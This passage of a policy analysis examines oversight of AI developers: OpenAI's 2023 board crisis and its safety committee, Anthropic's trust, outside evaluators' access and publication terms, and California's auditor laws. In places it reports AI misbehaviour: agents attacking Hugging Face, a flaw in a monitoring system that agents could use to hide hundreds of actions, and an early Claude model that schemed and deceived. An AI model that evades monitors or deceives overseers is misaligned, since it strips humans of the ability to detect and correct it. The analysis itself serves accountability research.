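OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than any of these bodies. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. The directors chose their own successors, and no shareholders could vote them out.

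On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

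Nobody successfully challenged the directors' right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors had formal authority but lacked real authority, partly because they were poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

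Better information alone would probably not have enabled OpenAI's directors to uphold their decision to fire Sam Altman. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior's decision takes effect once she makes it, but OpenAI's staff could have taken their work to Microsoft and left the directors in charge of a company without employees.

It is less clear whom OpenAI's board answered to. Its mission was to benefit humanity, but the public had no way to dismiss a director. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had legal authority over the charity, but neither publicly intervened during those five days. In practice the directors answered to the employees and Microsoft, because both could impose consequences. Both also had money at stake, and the employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

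Some people see the reversal as a healthy check on four directors who would not explain themselves, and others see it as proof that money overrode the mission. The facts are consistent with both views. A full explanation might have won over some employees, and the board would have needed to prepare one if it had been required to justify its decision to a regulator. The board might still have lost, because so much money was at stake.

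### OpenAI's safety committee

The attorneys general gained leverage when OpenAI needed their consent for the restructuring it completed in October 2025. Under their conditions, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of the nonprofit's board, can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings. The attorneys general meet regularly with the leadership, receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, and may hire experts at its expense. The nonprofit's board therefore has to deal regularly with an outside authority, which it did not have to do in 2023.

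Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more data. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging, but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened.

In its September 2026 assessment the group also gave several reasons to doubt the committee's independence and capacity:

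- Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would overrule the company help run it. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and by September it had not done so. Both directors it added in July run companies that are OpenAI customers.
- The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public sign that it has staff of its own.
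- OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Outsiders therefore don't know what counts as a safety decision, or whether a release has to wait for the committee or goes ahead unless it objects.
- OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but advised that stopping the test was not necessary. Nobody outside knows whether the committee heard about this.

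Not For Private Gain campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and its evidence doesn't fully support some of its verdicts. It rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first on safety, largely because incidents happened, but directors who consider only the mission can still misjudge a risk. Its criticism that the board lacks staff is stronger, because part-time directors without staff rely mostly on what the company tells them.

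OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit remains in control, and says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain takes this testimony as a sign that OpenAI does not regard the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his testimony is weak evidence for that conclusion.

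The conditions might change with OpenAI's planned public share sale, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that they won't. The attorneys general could object to any weakening. California's lawsuit over the attack does not, as far as reported, rely on these conditions.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first it could elect one out of five, and this rose to a majority as the company passed agreed dates and funding milestones. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 and chose the first five trustees, who cannot hold a financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, to the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

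The trustees have no vote on a release. If directors they had elected approved a reckless release, the trustees could replace them, but probably too late to stop it. They might also face the difficulty OpenAI's board faced, since Anthropic's employees and investors could threaten to leave too. Choosing directors gradually is less likely to provoke such threats than suddenly dismissing a chief executive.

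A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change Anthropic's trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The share of stockholders required rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic did not give the thresholds in its announcement, which makes it hard to judge how secure the trust is. The company and some groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, but Anthropic did not mention any such right for the public in the announcement.

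Without this clause, five people who choose their own successors could control a majority of the board and answer to nobody. Anthropic solved that problem by making the trustees accountable to stockholders, the group most likely to lose money when the trustees put safety first. A court or public regulator with the power to review the trustees would be safer, if it had enough expertise.

### What these cases can show

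| Body | Who chose the members | What it could decide | Who could remove members or end it | In a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Nothing | Google | Ended before it gave advice |
| Axon's board | Axon, then partly the board | Nothing | Axon could replace the board | Nine resigned; Axon paused the drone |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the co-chairs, then the board | Individual posts | Trustees, for misconduct; Meta can stop funding it | Meta obeys rulings and may refuse policy advice |
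| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The board | Who ran the company | In law, mainly the board itself | Directors gave way within five days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit's board | Safety measures and releases | The nonprofit's board | Two formal delays, with no reported resistance |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic, then the trustees | Who sits on the board | Stockholders, by supermajority | None known publicly |

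Like the Enron and PIP cases, these six can show how oversight fails but not how often it fails. Reporters write about councils that collapse but rarely about one that persuades an engineer to drop a feature.

The successes here were less visible. The Fleet 3 agreement appears in a report by Axon's own board, and the public learned about OpenAI's two delays because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit. Confidentiality also hides successes. If Axon's board had talked the company out of a product before outsiders heard of it, the members could never have mentioned it. Companies and their boards have the opposite bias, toward showing success, when they publish their own compliance figures.

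Pressure from outside the body seems to have mattered at Google and OpenAI, and probably at Axon. But well-known disputes will nearly always make such bodies look weak, even if they have influence of their own, because a dispute usually becomes public only when the body has failed to settle it inside the company. A fairer test would take every council that companies set up in a given period, including those with no public disputes, and compare the advice each gave with what the company then did. Confidential advice would make such a study difficult unless companies had to record it and open the records later.

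## What evaluators admitted into AI companies could see and say

Outside evaluators can't block a release or replace a director, but since early 2026 some have probably seen more of a developer's internal work than its part-time directors have. The public benefits only if the evaluators are also allowed to report what they saw, and developers have been slower to agree to that.

### Tests before release

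Evaluators used to work mainly on models that were nearly ready for release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which outside organisations had tested their models. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. It had given them early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which let the company choose which findings to publish.

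OpenAI describes this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, the teams examined whether the model could carry out long tasks alone, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. These tests covered what the model can do, but not how OpenAI trained it or what OpenAI's staff used it for before release. The tests could also be very short. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra.

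By June 2026 access was deeper, but OpenAI still controlled publication. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could use the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew to be careful, but they could not tell what the approval had changed.

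An evaluator can avoid such terms by testing models without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations with no company involvement, mostly of Chinese models that anyone can download. METR didn't need permission to publish these, but it saw nothing of how the companies worked.

### METR's pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined each company's internal use of AI instead of a model that was about to be released, so the work did not have to fit a launch date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure:

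1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its research was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval.

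The companies had no approval right, which was an improvement on the earlier evaluations, but they could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says companies removed some interesting details without any note in the text.

A company could also leave at any point before it had approved its disclosures, and METR would not tell anyone. Such an arrangement tends to lose the companies with the most to hide. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether another joined and left after seeing its private report.

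METR admits that it offered the silent exit partly to preserve its working relationships. For the same reason, it contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. That omission may have harmed the public most, because the worst of the four companies has little reason to improve if nobody can identify it. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

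In at least one later case, evaluators got more access than in the spring pilot but less freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. They could read internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff, though OpenAI escorted them and did not let its devices leave the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

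### The dispute over editorial control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay of 12 September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company also published seven principles for assessments, one of which gives the developer time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them. Computer security researchers commonly accept such a delay because attackers could exploit an unfixed flaw. The delay also lets the company announce the problem and the fix on the same day.

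In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been privately asking for much more control. As late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks, they wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

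The second measure would strain a field of a few dozen organisations. By DeAngelo's reasoning, it would also weaken the evaluators, because an evaluator that can work for only one developer has the most to lose by offending it.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

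The two replies still leave companies considerable control over what evaluators publish. Even without approving the full text, a company can remove the most important passages if it decides what counts as confidential. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic gives details of computing power and training as examples of what it can't share publicly, and an evaluator may need those details to explain why a model is risky.

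Anthropic's position seems to have changed within days. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved by 8 October. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. It isn't clear whether outside criticism caused the change or the two sides had finished negotiating.

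### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and only METR has reached this tier. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

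OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Reuters and Clubic report most of the known terms at Anthropic. Zvi quotes at length from the parties' announcements about the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
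|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | METR's own | Anthropic pays | METR takes no payment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Unsettled in September; narrower than METR's in October | One large training run and its monitoring records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Model internals during training |
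| Choice of staff and interviewees | Team: not reported. Employees may share freely | Not reported | No interviews listed | OpenAI pre-approves interviewees | OpenAI pre-approves interviewees | Not reported |
| Control of methods | METR | Not reported | METR, within the agreed run | Apollo, on four agreed claims | Transluce, on the agreed tests | Not reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Not reported | Not reported | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | Not reported | Not reported |
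| Publication | No approval needed | Anthropic approves new evaluators' reports | Not reported | Two reports | Nothing on internal-only models | Some findings; OpenAI is the main audience |
| Duration | Not reported | Investment planned over five years | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended | Not reported |
| Power to delay a release | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

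METR's agreement with Anthropic is the most generous of the six. Anthropic withholds only customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally tries to share even this when a question requires it. The six METR employees involved may not discuss their work with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but leaves fewer people inside METR who can catch the team's mistakes.

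Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a much larger project with fewer settled terms. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. When they announced the partnership, nobody had agreed on what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

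OpenAI's agreements are narrower than "employee-like access" suggests. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says evaluators can ask to speak with people it has not approved in advance.

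Messages and informal conversations matter because they can reveal questions the evaluator had not thought to ask. Each evaluator at OpenAI has an agreed subject, and an employee worried about something else may not be on any evaluator's list of people to interview.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo itself announced these terms. METR had proposed a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave, but the agreed scope was smaller, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR will still set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

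The rule for Transluce is harder to defend. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the agents' attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can cause harm before its release. If Transluce found a serious gap in the tests of such a model, the public would have to learn of it from OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would also cover how test results influence release decisions, which may be more useful to outsiders than another set of tests.

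Goodfire's work may help safety most directly, since Goodfire will look for faults while OpenAI is still training a model. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and it is closer to consulting than oversight.

Some protections may be better than they appear in the table. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, settling disputes, and how long evaluators wait before publishing.

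### What employees may tell evaluators

Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumours, but asking for confirmation alerts OpenAI that somebody talked. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning during training, and only a few people were on the approved list, OpenAI could probably guess who had said it.

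Employees had a recent reason to worry about that. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to The Indian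 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next".

OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information by three safety researchers, whom it fired. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and said they had supported the researchers' work and valued their willingness to challenge ideas. They did not say what the researchers had shared. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had given confidential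 information to an outside safety organisation.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone who helps an investigation may break a disclosure rule in good faith and may also have annoyed his managers. Either way, if other employees can't tell what their former colleagues did wrong, the safest course for them is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may share would protect them and make it easier for a company to prove a real breach. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, a standard that is at least easy to understand.

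The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. But OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four evaluators it admitted in November. The three still regard those terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that when he watched evaluators negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

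### The open letter's conditions

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". By mid-October it had more than 200 signatures. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Reuters reports three further demands: that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access, and are protected from retaliation.

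No developer is known to own or govern any of these evaluators. Goodfire comes closest to breaking this condition, because Anthropic took a small stake in it in 2025 and the condition covers all frontier companies, not only the one being examined. Zvi mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it has refused once.

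Accenture fails the condition on other business. It helps companies and governments use AI, and since December 2025 it has partnered with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses. A damaging report on Claude would therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps its own clients adopt. Anthropic cites Accenture's practical knowledge of how businesses use AI as a reason for choosing it, and that knowledge is valuable, but it comes from the same work that creates the conflict. METR meets the condition, though it uses the companies' models for free. No other significant business between OpenAI and either Apollo or Transluce has been reported.

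None of the reported agreements ties payment to what the evaluator finds. But a client can easily pay a fixed fee and still hire someone else the next year if it dislikes the findings. Gujarat's factories also paid their auditors regardless of the result, and the auditors still learned which results kept a client. Anthropic concedes that funding for this work should come from pooled or government money in the long term.

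METR has good control over its findings at Anthropic. Apollo has fairly good control at OpenAI, because OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects readers' ability to judge its conclusions. Accenture lacks sufficient control as long as Anthropic approves new evaluators' reports, and Transluce lacks it for internal models. Anthropic can reasonably want to know whether a new evaluator can keep secrets, but that would better justify a trial period with limited access than approval of the evaluator's conclusions.

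METR's access at Anthropic is the only evaluator access that is clearly broad. No reported term stops a developer from retaliating for a harsh report by declining to renew the evaluator's agreement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so.

### Who checks the evaluators

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much funding, it can more easily turn down bad terms, and losing one developer's goodwill would not close it. Donors could withdraw support if METR did poor work, but they usually can't see the confidential evidence, so they would have to judge the work largely by METR's reputation.

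Critics doubt that METR is independent. The best known is David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic describes the criticism more broadly, as concern that Anthropic and METR belong to the same AI safety movement. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

The reply answers only part of the criticism, because it does not exclude a donor who has invested in Anthropic but doesn't work there. Evaluators can also have ties that aren't financial. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left in 2024. People in such a small field have often worked together or share friends, and many hold similar views about which dangers matter. An evaluator with those views might examine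 loss of control carefully and pay less attention to issues such as discrimination or labour.

METR's published work gives some evidence against favouritism. In its first review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR found the claims inadequately supported. One critical review can't show that METR is never lenient, but it does suggest that shared beliefs need not produce flattering reports, since people who fear AI have their own reasons to want bad news published.

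Most possible replacements would face a version of Sacks's objection. Accenture has few ties to the AI safety movement but is a business partner of Anthropic's. A university department might have neither problem but lack the necessary security and staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. METR is embedded at Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI and has investigated incidents at both, so a blind spot at METR could now affect the public's view of two of the leading developers.

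Evaluators can also cause harm through poor security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and that somebody had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Its *How we protect confidential information* calls for security tests and audits at least once a year, with help from outside experts, and METR (2026) also says it periodically reviews who has access to what. These incidents were minor, but an organisation that can read a developer's internal systems will attract more capable attackers, so the companies' worries about leaks are at least partly justified.

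Pattern Labs, which OpenAI listed among its testers in 2025, has since renamed itself Irregular. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular. Developers can stop hiring a testing firm after such incidents, but the outside organisations whose systems the models entered had never hired Irregular, so their main remedy would be to sue.

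Readers also have trouble checking an evaluator's conclusions. In its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR tries to mark where it relied on non-public evidence, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report. Someone who disagrees with METR about Anthropic's internal survey can't get the survey to reexamine it. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work, as the colleges in Gujarat did for pollution readings, but no reported agreement provides for one.

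### Credibility without restraint

Some critics think this kind of evaluation may be worse than none. The company chooses the evaluator, agrees on the questions, and can later cite the evaluation when asked about something else. OpenAI did much the same with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack when California sued. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. Access also brings evaluators prestige and donations, so they may be slow to tell the public how little they could check.

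If the public and legislators relax because evaluators are inside, a developer could face less pressure than before. This is plausible, but nobody has measured whether it happens. The events of autumn 2026 don't fit it very well, because critics attacked OpenAI's agreements within a day and California sued the company on the day it signed them.

Outside evaluators' findings have sometimes changed what a developer did, which is the best answer to the critics. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and released a later version, in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's findings may not have been the only reason for the fix, since Anthropic's own tests had found similar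 behaviour.

In their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, though Reuters notes that the evaluators had not verified this. Earlier, in 2025, METR recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on the open model gpt-oss and, according to METR's list of updates, later published the recommendations with OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing a company's response is an easy way to let outsiders see which advice it took.

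In these cases the developer wanted the problem found and could fix it without giving up much. They show that evaluators can improve a willing company's work, but they are weak evidence of what would happen when a finding would cost a developer months of revenue. None of the autumn agreements requires a company to wait for the evaluator's report before a release.

Evaluators may have more influence through people who do have power over the company. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and could do so based on Apollo's findings if it receives them in time. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. NPR credits outside evaluators with making the public more aware of the risks. In each case the evaluator needs permission to speak plainly, so disputes over redaction affect evaluators' influence as well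 as reputation.

Evaluators can also make it harder for companies to claim too much. Apollo says each of its two reports on OpenAI will set out the questions it could not assess. If these questions appear on the first page, OpenAI will find it harder to cite the reports as evidence that its models are safe in general.

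## What audit laws and pledges grant, and what happened under an early mandate

When an evaluator's agreement with a developer expires, the developer decides whether to renew it. A law could give auditors access without the developer's consent, and could name someone to discipline auditors who do poor work. American states began to do both in 2026, mostly in separate laws.

Researchers had asked for both four years earlier. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. They surveyed the group anonymously, received 152 responses, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Much auditing then concerned bias, for example in facial recognition or hiring software, and not whether a model could help plan an attack. They recommended that governments:

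- require independent audits of AI systems against clearly defined standards
- make companies tell people when an algorithm takes decisions about them
- make companies disclose the main findings of audits so that other experts can review them
- take account of real harm, including through standard ways to report incidents
- involve the people an AI system is most likely to harm
- formally evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

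Auditors would gain business from the first recommendation. The last would burden them, so it is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate auditors more than developers. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" unless they are on it, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

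That definition leaves out much of what evaluators did in 2026. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so checking whether OpenAI follows its framework would presumably count as a covered audit. SecureBio's tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably would not count, because the state sets no limit on that ability.

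AB 1405's main rules on independence are:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that one would reasonably expect to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee from the developer does not count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not audit its own work, such as a monitoring system it designed for the developer.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer until they have finished.
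- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the developer in the subject of the audit.

The second rule would have stopped Arthur Andersen from checking internal audit work it had done for Enron. The first might be a problem for a firm like Accenture, which helps sell Claude to businesses. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. The rule on jobs also became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them apply for a job there the next day.

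The auditor must give the developer a report covering the audit's scope and results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the developer followed its own safety protocols. The report must also list anything within its scope that the auditor could not assess, including gaps in the access it received. Apollo had to negotiate a similar right with OpenAI. But the law gives the auditor no right of access, and it does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. If a developer refuses to hand over the monitoring records of a training run, the auditor can note the refusal in the report.

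The Government Operations Agency, a state department, keeps the register. It may investigate an auditor after somebody reports misconduct, and may remove the auditor from the register after notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. America's accounting oversight board inspects audits routinely, but the law does not require the agency to do so.

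Anyone can file a report, but hardly anyone besides the developer and the auditor's own employees will know enough to do so. The developer may be glad that the audit was lenient. AB 1405 forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report violations, or to use employment contracts to keep them quiet. This protection may matter more than any of the independence rules, since the agency is unlikely to hear of a bad audit in any other way.

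The law treats licensed accountants separately. If they comply with their profession's standards, they count as meeting the rules on independence and reports, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The large accounting firms can therefore enter AI auditing easily, and a system for disciplining them already exists. Their professional rules require competence in any work they take on, but a licence to audit accounts is little evidence that its holder understands AI agents.

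Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, but there are few. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. For now, auditors will have considerable freedom to choose which standard they apply.

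### Verification organisations and what they do for a developer in court

The second California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors. The same agency can designate auditors that show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations". Under the requirements, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but no payment that depends on the result. Every year they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their governance and funding, but they need not report their findings.

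The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation. The procedures must cover conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor record-keeping, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. These grounds are broad enough for the agency to act against most bad auditors, provided it finds out what they have done.

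SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. Developers might still want an audit for protection in lawsuits, though that protection weakened as the bill changed. In the original version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

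Mondaq finds the meaning of this phrase unclear, but thinks it suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored a weakness listed in the report, because a claimant who obtained the report could use it to show that the developer had known about the weakness. This risk might persuade some developers to fix what auditors find and others not to commission an audit.

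The final version is probably better for safety than the first. A certificate that defeats lawsuits is very valuable to a developer no matter who issues it, so certifiers would have competed to be lenient, as New York's emissions garages did. When a judge weighs an audit along with other evidence, the audit helps a developer more if the auditor is known to be strict. But fewer developers may want this kind of audit.

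The legislature also removed a public commission that, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft had set up to publish minimum standards for compliance with state law and more demanding ones for safety. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It does not mention seats in these groups for people whom AI systems might harm, though the agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups where appropriate.

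The definition of an audit in SB 813 also changed. A draft defined it as an assessment of whether an AI system met the minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. The final text refers only to internal controls, so an auditor could confirm that a developer has a working procedure for approving releases without judging whether the approved models are safe.

### The governor's order and his expert group

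Newsom brought some deadlines forward by executive order on 18 September, after the attack on Hugging Face. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order did not change the date in the statute, so unregistered auditors can keep working until 2029.

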